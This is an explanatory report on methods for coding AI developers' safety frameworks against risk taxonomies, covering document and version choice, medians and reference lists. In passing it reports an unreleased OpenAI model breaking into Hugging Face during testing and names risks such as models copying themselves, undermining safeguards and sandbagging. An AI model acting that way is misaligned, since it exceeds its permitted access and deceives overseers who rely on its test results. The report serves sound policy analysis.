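# Coding methods for measuring how fully AI safety frameworks cover a risk taxonomy

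## Safety frameworks, risk taxonomies and the idea of coverage

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable AI models. These risks include models helping someone make a biological weapon, large automated cyberattacks, and a model slipping out of its developer's control. Examples of such frameworks are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that works on the safety of frontier models.

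Since the documents are public and deal with similar questions, outsiders can compare them. One method is to take a list of AI risks, read each framework against it, and report how much of the list the framework covers. The public often sees only a single figure, such as "covers 3 of 24 risks". That figure depends on which documents the analysts read, which list they use and what they count as covering a risk, so two careful analysts can get different figures for the same framework.

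### From company policy to legal duty

METR proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and the first company policy appeared in September of that year. OpenAI (2023) released a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* calls the approach "responsible capability scaling". A company sets risk thresholds before its models reach them and commits in advance to what it will do when they do. Deciding early lets outsiders examine the plan while there is still time to object. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it also makes backsliding easier to spot, because readers can compare the next version with the published limit.

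In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company must set out the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how it will stay below them. If nothing can keep the risk below the threshold, the company must not develop or deploy the model. Four more companies signed later. The commitments were voluntary, and not every signatory had kept them. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published frameworks and six signatories with none, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

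Legislators then began using the same kind of document. The EU's AI Act places obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models on the European market. A company can show that it meets these obligations by signing a code of practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025 and describes in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signing is optional, but companies that decline must still meet the obligations and prove compliance another way.

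The campaign group that runs a public guide to the Act reproduces the relevant part of the code in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A signatory's framework has to include:

- criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, with measurable risk tiers and a justification for them
- the safeguards that each tier will require
- an estimate of when the company's models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far
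- an account of who is responsible for what, and of how the company will update the document

The signatory must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

California went further in one respect, by making a company's own safety framework enforceable. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. These developers must write, publish and comply with a framework that addresses ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of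 model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. The penalty may also encourage vague frameworks, because a company is less likely to violate a framework that makes few specific commitments.

California also allows companies to redact what they publish, for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or public safety. The version an outside analyst reads may therefore contain less detail than the one a European regulator receives. The analyst may also have more than one document to read. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices line up with the Californian and European rules, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI,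 2026).

New York enacted a comparable law in December 2025, and Illinois has approved another. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine of these bills, codes and voluntary commitments. All nine call for a published framework, but they differ on which risks it should address. The American bills all include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. The EU adds harms to society such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. A framework can therefore satisfy California's law and still omit risks on the EU's list.

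### What a framework contains

Most frameworks have five kinds of content: risk domains, thresholds, evaluations, safeguards and governance. OpenAI's handling of cyberattacks shows how they fit together.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three domains: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each domain has two thresholds, High and Critical, which describe what a model could do or help someone do. Evaluations, which are tests for dangerous capabilities or tendencies, show whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. As part of the framework's governance, an internal advisory group reviews and approves the account of how each domain could lead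 to severe harm.

In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, a result its safety framework had never produced before. *Path to Astra*, published by OpenAI, explains that with suitable tools and access, the model could find new security flaws in a wide range of hardened systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. The finding triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had by then already announced it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building.

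Other frameworks lack some of these parts. METR found measures to prevent misuse after release in all twelve frameworks, and protection of model weights in eleven. Nine had capability thresholds; Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had none. Eight set conditions for halting development. Seven included an intention to test models in a way that brings out their full capabilities, because a weaker test can make a dangerous model look safe.

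Even the fuller documents omit a good deal. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared frameworks with international risk management standards and found that frameworks often do not explain what the company means by "risk", why it set a threshold where it did, or what a test result implies about the likelihood and severity of harm. An analyst recording how a framework treats a risk has to decide how to handle these omissions.

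### Coding a document against a list of risks

A risk taxonomy is an organised list of risks, usually with a definition for each category. For example, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and divides these into eight narrower topics, including cyberattacks, loss of control and effects on the labour market. When analysts compare frameworks against such a list, it becomes a reference taxonomy.

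Coding means giving the document a value for each category in the taxonomy, following written rules called a codebook. The codebook has to define every category and specify which text gets which code, because companies do not write their policies with anyone's taxonomy in mind. METR's survey includes a table of the threats that each policy covers, largely in the companies' own terms. Google DeepMind's entry lists "Machine Learning R&D" and "Misalignment" as separate items, while Naver's lists "Loss of Control". Without a codebook, two readers may disagree about whether Naver's policy covers the risk of AI that automates AI research.

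One framework paired with one risk category makes a cell, and each cell receives one code. All the cells together form the coverage matrix. The one below has three invented frameworks, Alder, Birch and Cedar, and five risks, which gives fifteen cells. Its codebook is deliberately crude:

- 0: the framework does not name the risk
- 1: the framework names the risk, but lacks a threshold, an evaluation or a safeguard for it
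- 2: the framework names the risk and gives it all three

| Risk category | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Cyberattacks | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss of control | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Large-scale manipulation | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Labour market disruption | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Breadth, counting codes 1 and 2** | 2/5 = 40% | 4/5 = 80% | 3/5 = 60% |
| **Breadth, counting code 2 only** | 2/5 = 40% | 1/5 = 20% | 0/5 = 0% |

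Breadth is the share of categories that a framework addresses at or above some stated minimum:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{\text{categories covered}}{\text{categories listed}}$$

Depth is how substantially the framework treats a given risk, which here is the difference between a 1 (a mention) and a 2 (full treatment). If a mention counts as coverage, Birch ranks first with 80% and Alder last with 40%. If only full treatment counts, Alder ranks first and Cedar falls to 0%. The documents and codes are the same in both cases, so a breadth figure is nearly meaningless unless it is reported with the minimum code that counts as coverage.

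None of the three invented companies mentions labour market disruption, and METR's table has no entry for it for any of the twelve real ones. This may not be a failing, since the Seoul commitments were for frameworks "focused on severe risks" and a company could fairly reply that unemployment was out of scope. The denominator still includes every category on the list, whether or not the companies set out to address it.

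### Words on paper and what companies do

People who cite coverage figures tend to run together three questions:

1. Does the framework name the risk?
2. How substantially does it treat the risk?
3. Does the company do what it wrote?

Coding shows whether a framework names a risk and how substantially it treats that risk, but not whether the company follows the framework. Alder's score of 2 for cyberattacks means that the text contains a threshold, an evaluation and a safeguard. A coder who reads only the framework cannot tell whether Alder ran the evaluation before its last release.

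This happens in practice. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the customary report on a model's testing, even though the company had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Conversely, a company with careful internal practices but a sparse public document will look worse than it is. Sometimes the relevant fact is not the kind that a policy contains. When an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing in 2026, the company's monitoring was not running on that model because, according to its chief scientist, OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin's readers learned this from the company's statements after the event and could not have learned it from the Preparedness Framework.

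The official texts distinguish between what a safety framework says and what the company does. The EU code requires signatories to assess both "Framework adequacy", whether the measures suit the risks, and "Framework adherence", whether the company followed them. The Seoul commitments make the same distinction when they call on companies to explain what role outsiders play in assessing each.

Adequacy is also more demanding than depth. A company can earn the code for defining a threshold even if it sets the threshold so high that a dangerous model falls below it. Stelling and colleagues say their criteria can be used to check whether a framework describes a process, but not whether the process is any good. Judging that would require internal documents and data on whether the safeguards work.

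### Who measures coverage, and why

Regulators can use coverage assessments to check whether a framework contains what the law requires and to see where the law itself may need extending. Researchers use them to track changes between versions and to find risks that the whole industry neglects. Campaign groups want comparisons that the public will notice. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), for instance, compares five companies' frameworks with the EU code's measures on identifying risks. Stelling and colleagues also see a use for investors, who could gauge their exposure to AI risks, and for businesses that build products on another company's model and may inherit its liabilities. Developers can learn from the comparison too, and once one company has published detailed thresholds, its rivals will find it harder to argue that doing so is impractical.

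Some of these studies are descriptive surveys, which record what the documents contain without judging its quality. METR, for example, counts nine policies with capability thresholds. Others are scored assessments, which also judge the quality of the contents and score it with grades or percentages. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is a scored assessment. It acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published fuller frameworks, but finds that the documents have "weak teeth" because some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

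## Choosing which documents and versions to code

Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which rates companies' wider safety practices as well as their frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to differences in what counted as evidence. They credited only explicit commitments in the frameworks, while other assessments also credited research output and reports on model testing.

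Analysts need to choose the set of documents they will code before they start coding. They have to decide which kinds of document to read, which framework to use if a company has two, which version to use, and what to do about companies that have published nothing.

### Frameworks alone, or everything a company publishes

SaferAI, the organisation where Stelling and colleagues did their study, has tried both approaches. Its first ratings, in 2024, drew on all public documents, including research papers and system cards (also called model cards). For the later study it read only the frameworks, for three reasons:

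- A framework is a formal commitment to an ongoing practice, whereas a system card or paper may describe something the company did once.
- Some companies publish far more than others, so reading everything could favour the larger ones.
- System cards vary in depth even between models from the same company, which makes consistent scoring difficult.

One-off reports may not show whether a company still follows the practices they describe. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described an open-ended form of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. If its current framework doesn't mention the practice, a coder can't tell whether Anthropic still does it or dropped it after one experiment.

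The drawback of coding only the frameworks is that a risk the company handles elsewhere counts as omitted. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to the company's Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. If the reference taxonomy includes everyday harms such as biased answers, a coder who reads only the frameworks will enter a zero for them, however much testing Anthropic has done. The zero correctly describes the framework, but it would be wrong to report that Anthropic "ignores" bias.

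The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives some idea of how much the choice of documents matters, because its reviewers grade safety frameworks separately from other evidence. For their frameworks, Google DeepMind received a C and Meta a C-minus, one step apart. For information sharing, which includes a company's wider disclosures and public commitments, they received a B-minus and a D-plus, four steps apart. Much of Google DeepMind's lead therefore comes from outside its framework. The choice of documents doesn't explain all of the disagreement, since Stelling and colleagues also marked Google DeepMind down for discretionary wording. A one-point difference between two companies is also too small to support a ranking.

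Anthropic's newer documents also don't fit neatly into SaferAI's division between lasting commitments and one-off reports. Its policy now requires a Risk Report every three to six months and leaves much of what a coder would look for, including test results and the safeguards in place, to those reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, spends more than sixty pages on misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, a risk that takes up one row in the policy's table of thresholds. The reports also serve partly as commitments, because Anthropic has promised either to keep its practices in line with what a report describes or to disclose noteworthy departures.

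A reasonable compromise would be to include documents that the framework requires, but code them in a separate column. Readers could then see which codes come from the framework and which come from a report that the company will replace within months. The Future of Life Institute similarly puts implemented tests and frameworks in separate domains.

### When a company has two frameworks

Even a rule to code only frameworks can leave more than one document for the same company. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduced a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's law and other regulatory requirements. The Responsible Scaling Policy remained the company's voluntary policy, which could go beyond the law or differ from it. OpenAI has a similar division between its *Frontier Governance Framework* and its Preparedness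 Framework.

The paired documents cover different risks. The table compares them, using Anthropic's own summaries for its compliance framework.

| Risk | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Listed | Threshold | Threshold |
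| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Listed | Research category | Named, no threshold |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Listed | Threshold | Threshold |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | Listed in a later summary | Not tracked | Named, no threshold |
| Loss of control | Threshold | Listed | Research categories, plus a threshold for self-improvement | Thresholds, partly exploratory |

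OpenAI's "research categories" are risks it considers important but less ready to trigger safeguards. They include a model copying itself autonomously, undermining safeguards, or sandbagging (hiding its abilities during tests) (Samadi, 2026, *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*).

Whether Anthropic has any stated coverage of cyberattacks to code, beyond general language, depends on which document is used. Stelling and colleagues had both of Anthropic's frameworks available and chose the Responsible Scaling Policy, then at version 2.2, because it was more comprehensive. Choosing on that basis would be harder now, because Anthropic says the current policy is not designed to be comprehensive and that separate documents will deal with legal requirements beyond its scope.

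A study of legal obligations should use the compliance documents, because the companies have designated them under California's law. For a study of what a company considers good practice, the voluntary policy is the better source. A study of whether the company has addressed a risk anywhere in its frameworks needs both. OpenAI says its two documents together set out its practices, and the newer one refers to an appendix of the older one for details of who approves a release.

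Reading both documents also causes problems. A company with two frameworks has more text that can earn codes, which restores the advantage for prolific publishers that SaferAI was trying to remove. The two documents may also use the same words for different things. Samadi notes that the Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A coder who combines a threshold from one with a definition of harm from the other will describe a policy that OpenAI doesn't have.

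A company's public compliance document may not be the full one. For example, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework serves as a public summary of its Safety & Security Framework under the EU code. An outsider can code the summary, but a risk missing from it may still be covered in the version for regulators.

### How quickly a coded version goes out of date

Stelling and colleagues coded the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in May 2025. After their assessment period closed, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and four more versions by 8 July. Version 3.4 is the current one on Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026. Anthropic's 34%, the highest score in the SaferAI study, therefore applies to a version five behind the current one.

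Some of those revisions matter much more than others. Version 3.0, which Anthropic calls a "comprehensive rewrite", changed the central promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one developer pauses while less careful ones carry on, the world may end up less safe. A coder who gave version 2.2 credit for an unconditional commitment to pause therefore can't carry that code over to version 3.0.

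The list of risks also changed. Version 2.2 had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the table in version 3.4 lists only chemical and biological ones. If the taxonomy has a separate category for nuclear weapons, the framework's code for that category may need to change.

By contrast, Anthropic's changelog records no risk added or removed in versions 3.1 to 3.4. Those revisions addressed matters such as external review and reworked the thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for automated research. A breadth figure based on version 3.0 would probably still hold in December 2026, but an analyst measuring depth would need to recheck the thresholds.

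A coder could record a threshold, nothing or a bare mention for manipulation, depending on which OpenAI document they code. The first Preparedness Framework had a Critical threshold for persuasion, set at content able to make almost anyone act on a belief that runs against their own interests. Version 2, from April 2025, dropped the category, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported. OpenAI said persuasion didn't meet its criteria for severe harm. The blogger thezvi found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that society may have to do much of the work of resisting persuasive AI, but that this doesn't excuse the developer. The risk returned in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation" in the Frontier Governance Framework, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and sets no thresholds.

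By contrast, an update to Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added coverage of manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company, according to the Future of Life Institute. Samadi reports that by June 2026 the framework also distinguished "Tracked" from "Critical" Capability Levels. A codebook written for a framework with only critical levels would need a rule for the tracked ones.

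It isn't always obvious which text is in force. Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, but OpenAI still used it to classify Astra on 1 September. Later that month, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that OpenAI was working on a framework to codify its safety practices for training. *Managing frontier AI risk*, an OpenAI post from 18 November, describes how the company contains and monitors models, but it is not a new framework. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework therefore still appears to be the latest full text in December 2026, although it may be a poor guide to what OpenAI now does.

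Studies also need a rule for handling drafts. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the company removed them from the final version in August 2025, according to Stelling and colleagues. Grok 4, released a month earlier, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. Coding the draft would have credited xAI with limits it never adopted in final form, while coding only the final text would have missed their removal.

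A coverage study should at least record each document's version number and effective date, and the date collection stopped. When companies revised their frameworks during the SaferAI assessment, the researchers rescored the affected criteria and checked the other companies' scores for consistency. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons between versions, which make it easier to update the coding later, and METR's *Published company policies* lists all nine versions of Anthropic's policy. OpenAI has promised to publish material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, with reasons, within 30 days. Without published comparisons or reasons, an analyst has to compare the texts line by line, and may still not know whether a company deleted a commitment by mistake, to correct an error, or because it no longer wanted to be bound by it.

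### Companies with no framework

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories, the ones METR lists as having published a framework. The study's median score of 18% therefore excludes the six companies they name as not having published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

The twelve scores, in order, are 34, 33, 24, 21, 20, 18, 18, 16, 16, 11, 10 and 8. The median is the average of the sixth and seventh, which are both 18. With six zeros added there are eighteen scores, so the median becomes the average of the ninth and tenth:

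$$\frac{16 + 11}{2} = 13.5\%$$

That is a quarter lower, even though no framework changed. The remaining two signatories, IBM and Samsung, are borderline cases. If they also count as zero, the median is 10.5%, and it stays the same if each scores anything up to 10%.

| Companies included | Number | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks only | 12 | 18% |
| Plus the six non-publishers, as zero | 18 | 13.5% |
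| Plus IBM and Samsung, as zero | 20 | 10.5% |

The case for counting zeros for companies that promised a framework but didn't publish one is that the industry's median shouldn't rise because companies disclose less. If the zeros are left out, a company can lower the median by publishing a weak framework but not by breaking its promise to publish. For example, if Magic, Naver and Cohere, the three lowest scorers, withdrew their frameworks, the median of the remaining nine would rise to 20%.

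The argument for leaving out companies that haven't published a framework is that there is no text to code. On SaferAI's scale, a zero means that a framework doesn't mention something. If Mistral AI also got a zero for not publishing a framework, the average would mix the quality of frameworks with how common they are. It is also unclear which non-publishers to include. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the commitments, but they develop advanced models, and adding them as zeros lowers the median to 9%. With thirteen non-publishers, the median would be zero whatever the twelve frameworks contained.

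The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, lets its reviewers grade companies that have no framework. In the safety frameworks domain, Mistral and DeepSeek received an F, while Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) received a D-minus. The institute attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to the regulation they operate under. That may be fair in an assessment of companies, but doing the same in a coverage matrix would credit companies for rules they didn't write.

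A study of what frameworks contain should exclude signatories without a published framework from the median rather than score them as zero. Excluding them from a claim about the industry, or about whether companies kept their Seoul promises, makes the result look better than it is. The simplest way to avoid confusing the two kinds of claim is to report both that twelve of twenty signatories had published a framework and that the median score among those twelve was 18%.

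## Choosing the reference list of risks

After choosing their documents, analysts need a list of risks to compare them against. Some lists have four entries and others have more than twenty, so a framework that covers everything on a short list may cover very little of a long one.

### Lists that catalogue and lists that select

The longest of the commonly used lists comes from the AI Risk Repository, a public database maintained by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024) searched academic databases and preprint servers for documents that classify AI risks, followed up citations and asked experts what they had missed. From more than 17,000 records they kept 43 documents and copied from them 777 risks in the original wording.

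They sorted the risks by a method called best-fit framework synthesis: take an existing classification, try to fit every item into it, and change the categories when items don't fit. The team started from a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas. Many risks had no place in it, especially those to do with system safety, security vulnerabilities, and competition between developers. After several rounds of changes, the list had seven domains:

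- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harms
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

These contained 23 subdomains, and the team later added a 24th.

The repository catalogues risks from published classifications and doesn't record how likely or severe they are. The welfare of AI systems has its own subdomain, although only 2% of the original documents mentioned it, while biological weapons share a subdomain with cyberattacks and every other kind of weapon.

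The 2026 International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, is more selective and covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It omits bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition addressed. Bengio and colleagues did not select risks by severity alone, since the eight remaining topics include scams, unreliable systems and effects on jobs as well as biological weapons.

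The EU's code of practice requires companies to always assess four specified risks and then look for others. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four as CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the wider search covers risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, with examples including major accidents and harm to democratic processes. An analyst can count the four specified risks, but the wider search has no fixed number of entries because each company compiles its own list for each model.

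California's Senate Bill 53 defines catastrophic risk instead of listing risks. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. An analyst could turn these three behaviors into three rows of a coverage matrix, or four if cyberattacks and other crimes get separate rows, but there would be no row for manipulation.

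Stelling and colleagues assessed coverage of known risks (criterion 1.1.1) using a short list of four suggested domains: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which includes automated AI research. These are almost the same as the EU's four. The score also depends on detail, so it doesn't measure breadth alone. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four domains, but it scored 43%. OpenAI scored 63%, largely because it divided the risks of autonomous AI into several subcategories.

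| List | How its makers built it | Entries | Purpose | Bias and environmental harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Sorted risks from published taxonomies | 24 | Catalogue | Both included |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Expert writing team chose topics | 8 | Select emerging risks | Neither has its own topic |
| EU code, specified risks | Fixed in the code | 4 | Select severe risks | Neither included |
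| EU code, wider search | Each company compiles its own | No fixed number | Find further systemic risks | Depends on the company |
| Senate Bill 53 | Legal definition | 3 or 4 | Select catastrophic risks | Neither included |
| SaferAI criterion 1.1.1 | Researchers suggested domains | 4 | Select severe risks | Neither included |

### Why frameworks for severe risks score low on long lists

Suppose a company's framework treats all four of the EU's specified risks as thoroughly as anyone could want. On the EU's short list it covers four out of four. On the MIT list, a generous coder could give it credit for five subdomains: large-scale disinformation and influence, cyberattacks and weapons, fraud and targeted manipulation, AI pursuing its own goals, and AI with dangerous capabilities. (Some of these overlap, which causes difficulties when matching text to categories.) The highest breadth it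 can reach is therefore

$$\frac{5}{24} \approx 21\%$$

Better thresholds or stronger safeguards for those four risks wouldn't raise the figure. To get above 21%, the company would have to write about other risks, such as discrimination, overreliance on chatbots or the energy use of data centres. Some subdomains would be out of place in a company's safety framework. "Governance failure", for example, is mainly about regulation that can't keep up with the technology.

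Research papers also scored low when Slattery and colleagues coded their own sources. A 2023 paper on dangerous capabilities by Shevlane and colleagues, led by Google DeepMind with co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic, covered two of the 23 subdomains (9%). Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's *An overview of catastrophic AI risks*, also from 2023, covered six (26%). These scores are low because most of the list falls outside the papers' subjects, and they don't suggest that either paper neglected its own subject.

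A coverage score depends on how finely the list divides each subject, as well as on the list's length. CBRN weapons and cyberattacks make up half of the EU's four specified risks, but they share one of MIT's 24 subdomains, while socioeconomic and environmental harms have six. If each subdomain counts equally, environmental harm counts for as much as all weapons and cyberattacks combined, whether or not the analyst intended that. Broad subdomains can also hide important changes. When Anthropic dropped its nuclear and radiological thresholds, its breadth on the MIT list would have stayed the same, because covering biological weapons is still enough for the subdomain to count as covered.

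### Whether an omission is a gap

One could argue that the low scores are deserved, because many of the omitted harms are already happening. When Slattery and colleagues published their list, the AI Incident Database held more than 3,000 cases in which AI systems had caused harm or nearly done so. If analysts measure a company's framework only against the risks the company chose, it can improve its score by choosing fewer. Slattery and colleagues raise a similar concern about who decides which risks an audit should include, and they cite Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks as examples limited to a narrow set. The EU code also gives the argument some legal support, since companies that sign it must consider risks beyond the four it specifies.

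The developers' side of the argument appears in the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It maintains that many developers already have broader risk management policies, and that safety frameworks add a layer of scrutiny for risks that ordinary methods may not handle. Frameworks can require a company to halt development, which would be an extreme response to most AI problems. The forum argues that this treatment suits risks with four features:

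- The model makes the danger greater than existing tools, such as search engines, already do.
- The harm could be severe and large in scale, such as tens of billions of dollars in damage.
- There is a credible route from the model to the harm, even if the harm is unlikely.
- The harm could happen too quickly to stop, or be impossible to reverse.

OpenAI and Meta use similar criteria to decide which risks to include in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues attribute the same five to both companies: a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. "Net new" means the model lets people do something they couldn't already do with existing tools. The Future of Life Institute lists only four criteria for Meta, omitting measurability, so the two companies may not share all five.

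These criteria give a fairly good reason for leaving out bias. Biased hiring software is a plausible and measurable risk, but employers discriminated long before they had AI, and a company that finds the bias can usually correct it before thousands of people die. Environmental harm is a slightly harder case because emissions are difficult to reverse. But they build up over years, and no single model comes close to causing the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that OpenAI requires, so leaving out environmental harm isn't a mistake by these criteria either.

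Harmful manipulation is a harder case. Google DeepMind includes it and the EU code requires it, but OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025, saying it didn't meet the criteria. Anthropic consulted experts and left it out of version 2.2 because it considered the capability "not yet sufficiently understood" to include. Cohere rejected nuclear and radiological risks and the risk of AI copying itself for a similar reason, arguing that studies of these risks often lacked clear threat models or well-developed methods.

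Poor evidence is a reason to doubt that a company can test for a risk today, but it has little bearing on how bad the harm would be. Excluding risks because the evidence is poor also seems inconsistent with the forum's own position. The same rule would exclude autonomous behaviour, which the forum says belongs in a framework even though it acknowledges that such risks are entirely novel and lack established methods of assessment. The forum also says that frameworks must prepare for risks that have not yet emerged.

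The bigger weakness in the developers' reply is that companies rarely show they have applied their criteria. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve companies monitored two to four domains, and most did not explain why they had left others out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for documenting their reasons. OpenAI and Meta published their criteria but did not explain why the excluded risks did not meet them. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind attributed its choice of domains to "early research" without describing a formal method. These findings are about the 2025 versions of the frameworks, and some companies have since revised their lists.

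An omission would also matter less if the company had a reliable way of noticing new risks and adding them. Stelling and colleagues scored every company between 0% and 10% on this. The Future of Life Institute's comparison rates Meta more favorably because Meta holds workshops with experts to look for new catastrophic outcomes and designs new assessments if it finds any. The two evaluations may differ on how new a risk has to be to count. Experts at a workshop can find new ways of making a chemical weapon without looking for risks beyond chemical weapons.

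The forum's argument shows that a safety framework may leave risks out, but not that a particular company was right to leave out a particular risk. A codebook can keep those questions separate by using different codes for risks the framework never mentions, risks it excludes with a reason, and risks it assigns to another named policy, as Anthropic does with its Usage Policy. Readers who disagree about whether bias belongs in a safety framework could then use the same matrix and add up the codes differently.

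### Lists based on the documents they measure

Using the Frontier Model Forum's three risk domains as the reference taxonomy would give every member a score of at least 67%. The domains are CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour, and the Forum reports that every member's framework includes risks in at least two of them. An analyst might still choose this list because it seems fairer to judge companies against risks that the industry itself agrees are important.

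That result would be circular. The forum took its three domains from what its members had written, so their frameworks were bound to match those domains fairly well. One of the main reasons for measuring coverage is to find neglected risks, but a list made this way can't include a risk that every company ignores. The forum's list also leaves out harmful manipulation, which only some companies include. This isn't a fault in the forum's report, which set out to survey common practice.

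MIT's list has a milder version of the same problem. Slattery and colleagues developed it from Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy, and the three Weidinger papers in their sample covered 57%, 57% and 65% of the subdomains, against an average of 34%. Some of that lead reflects real breadth, because Slattery and colleagues chose the taxonomy partly for being one of the most comprehensive available. It is hard to say how much of the rest arises because the list started with Weidinger's categories.

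For company safety frameworks, the circularity is weaker still, since the original 43 documents included none. But the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) added nine documents, including the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. Anyone who now codes that framework against the MIT list is using a database that draws partly on it. The update kept the same 24 subdomains, so the practical effect is probably small. It could grow, because Slattery and colleagues expect the database to include companies' scaling plans over time. An analyst can guard against this by using a version of the list that predates the documents under study.

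### When the list changes

The MIT list has had four versions from August 2024 to December 2025, and its source documents have increased from 43 to 74. According to *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, one update added a subdomain for multi-agent risks. These are risks that arise when AI systems interact, such as collusion or failures that spread from one system to the next.

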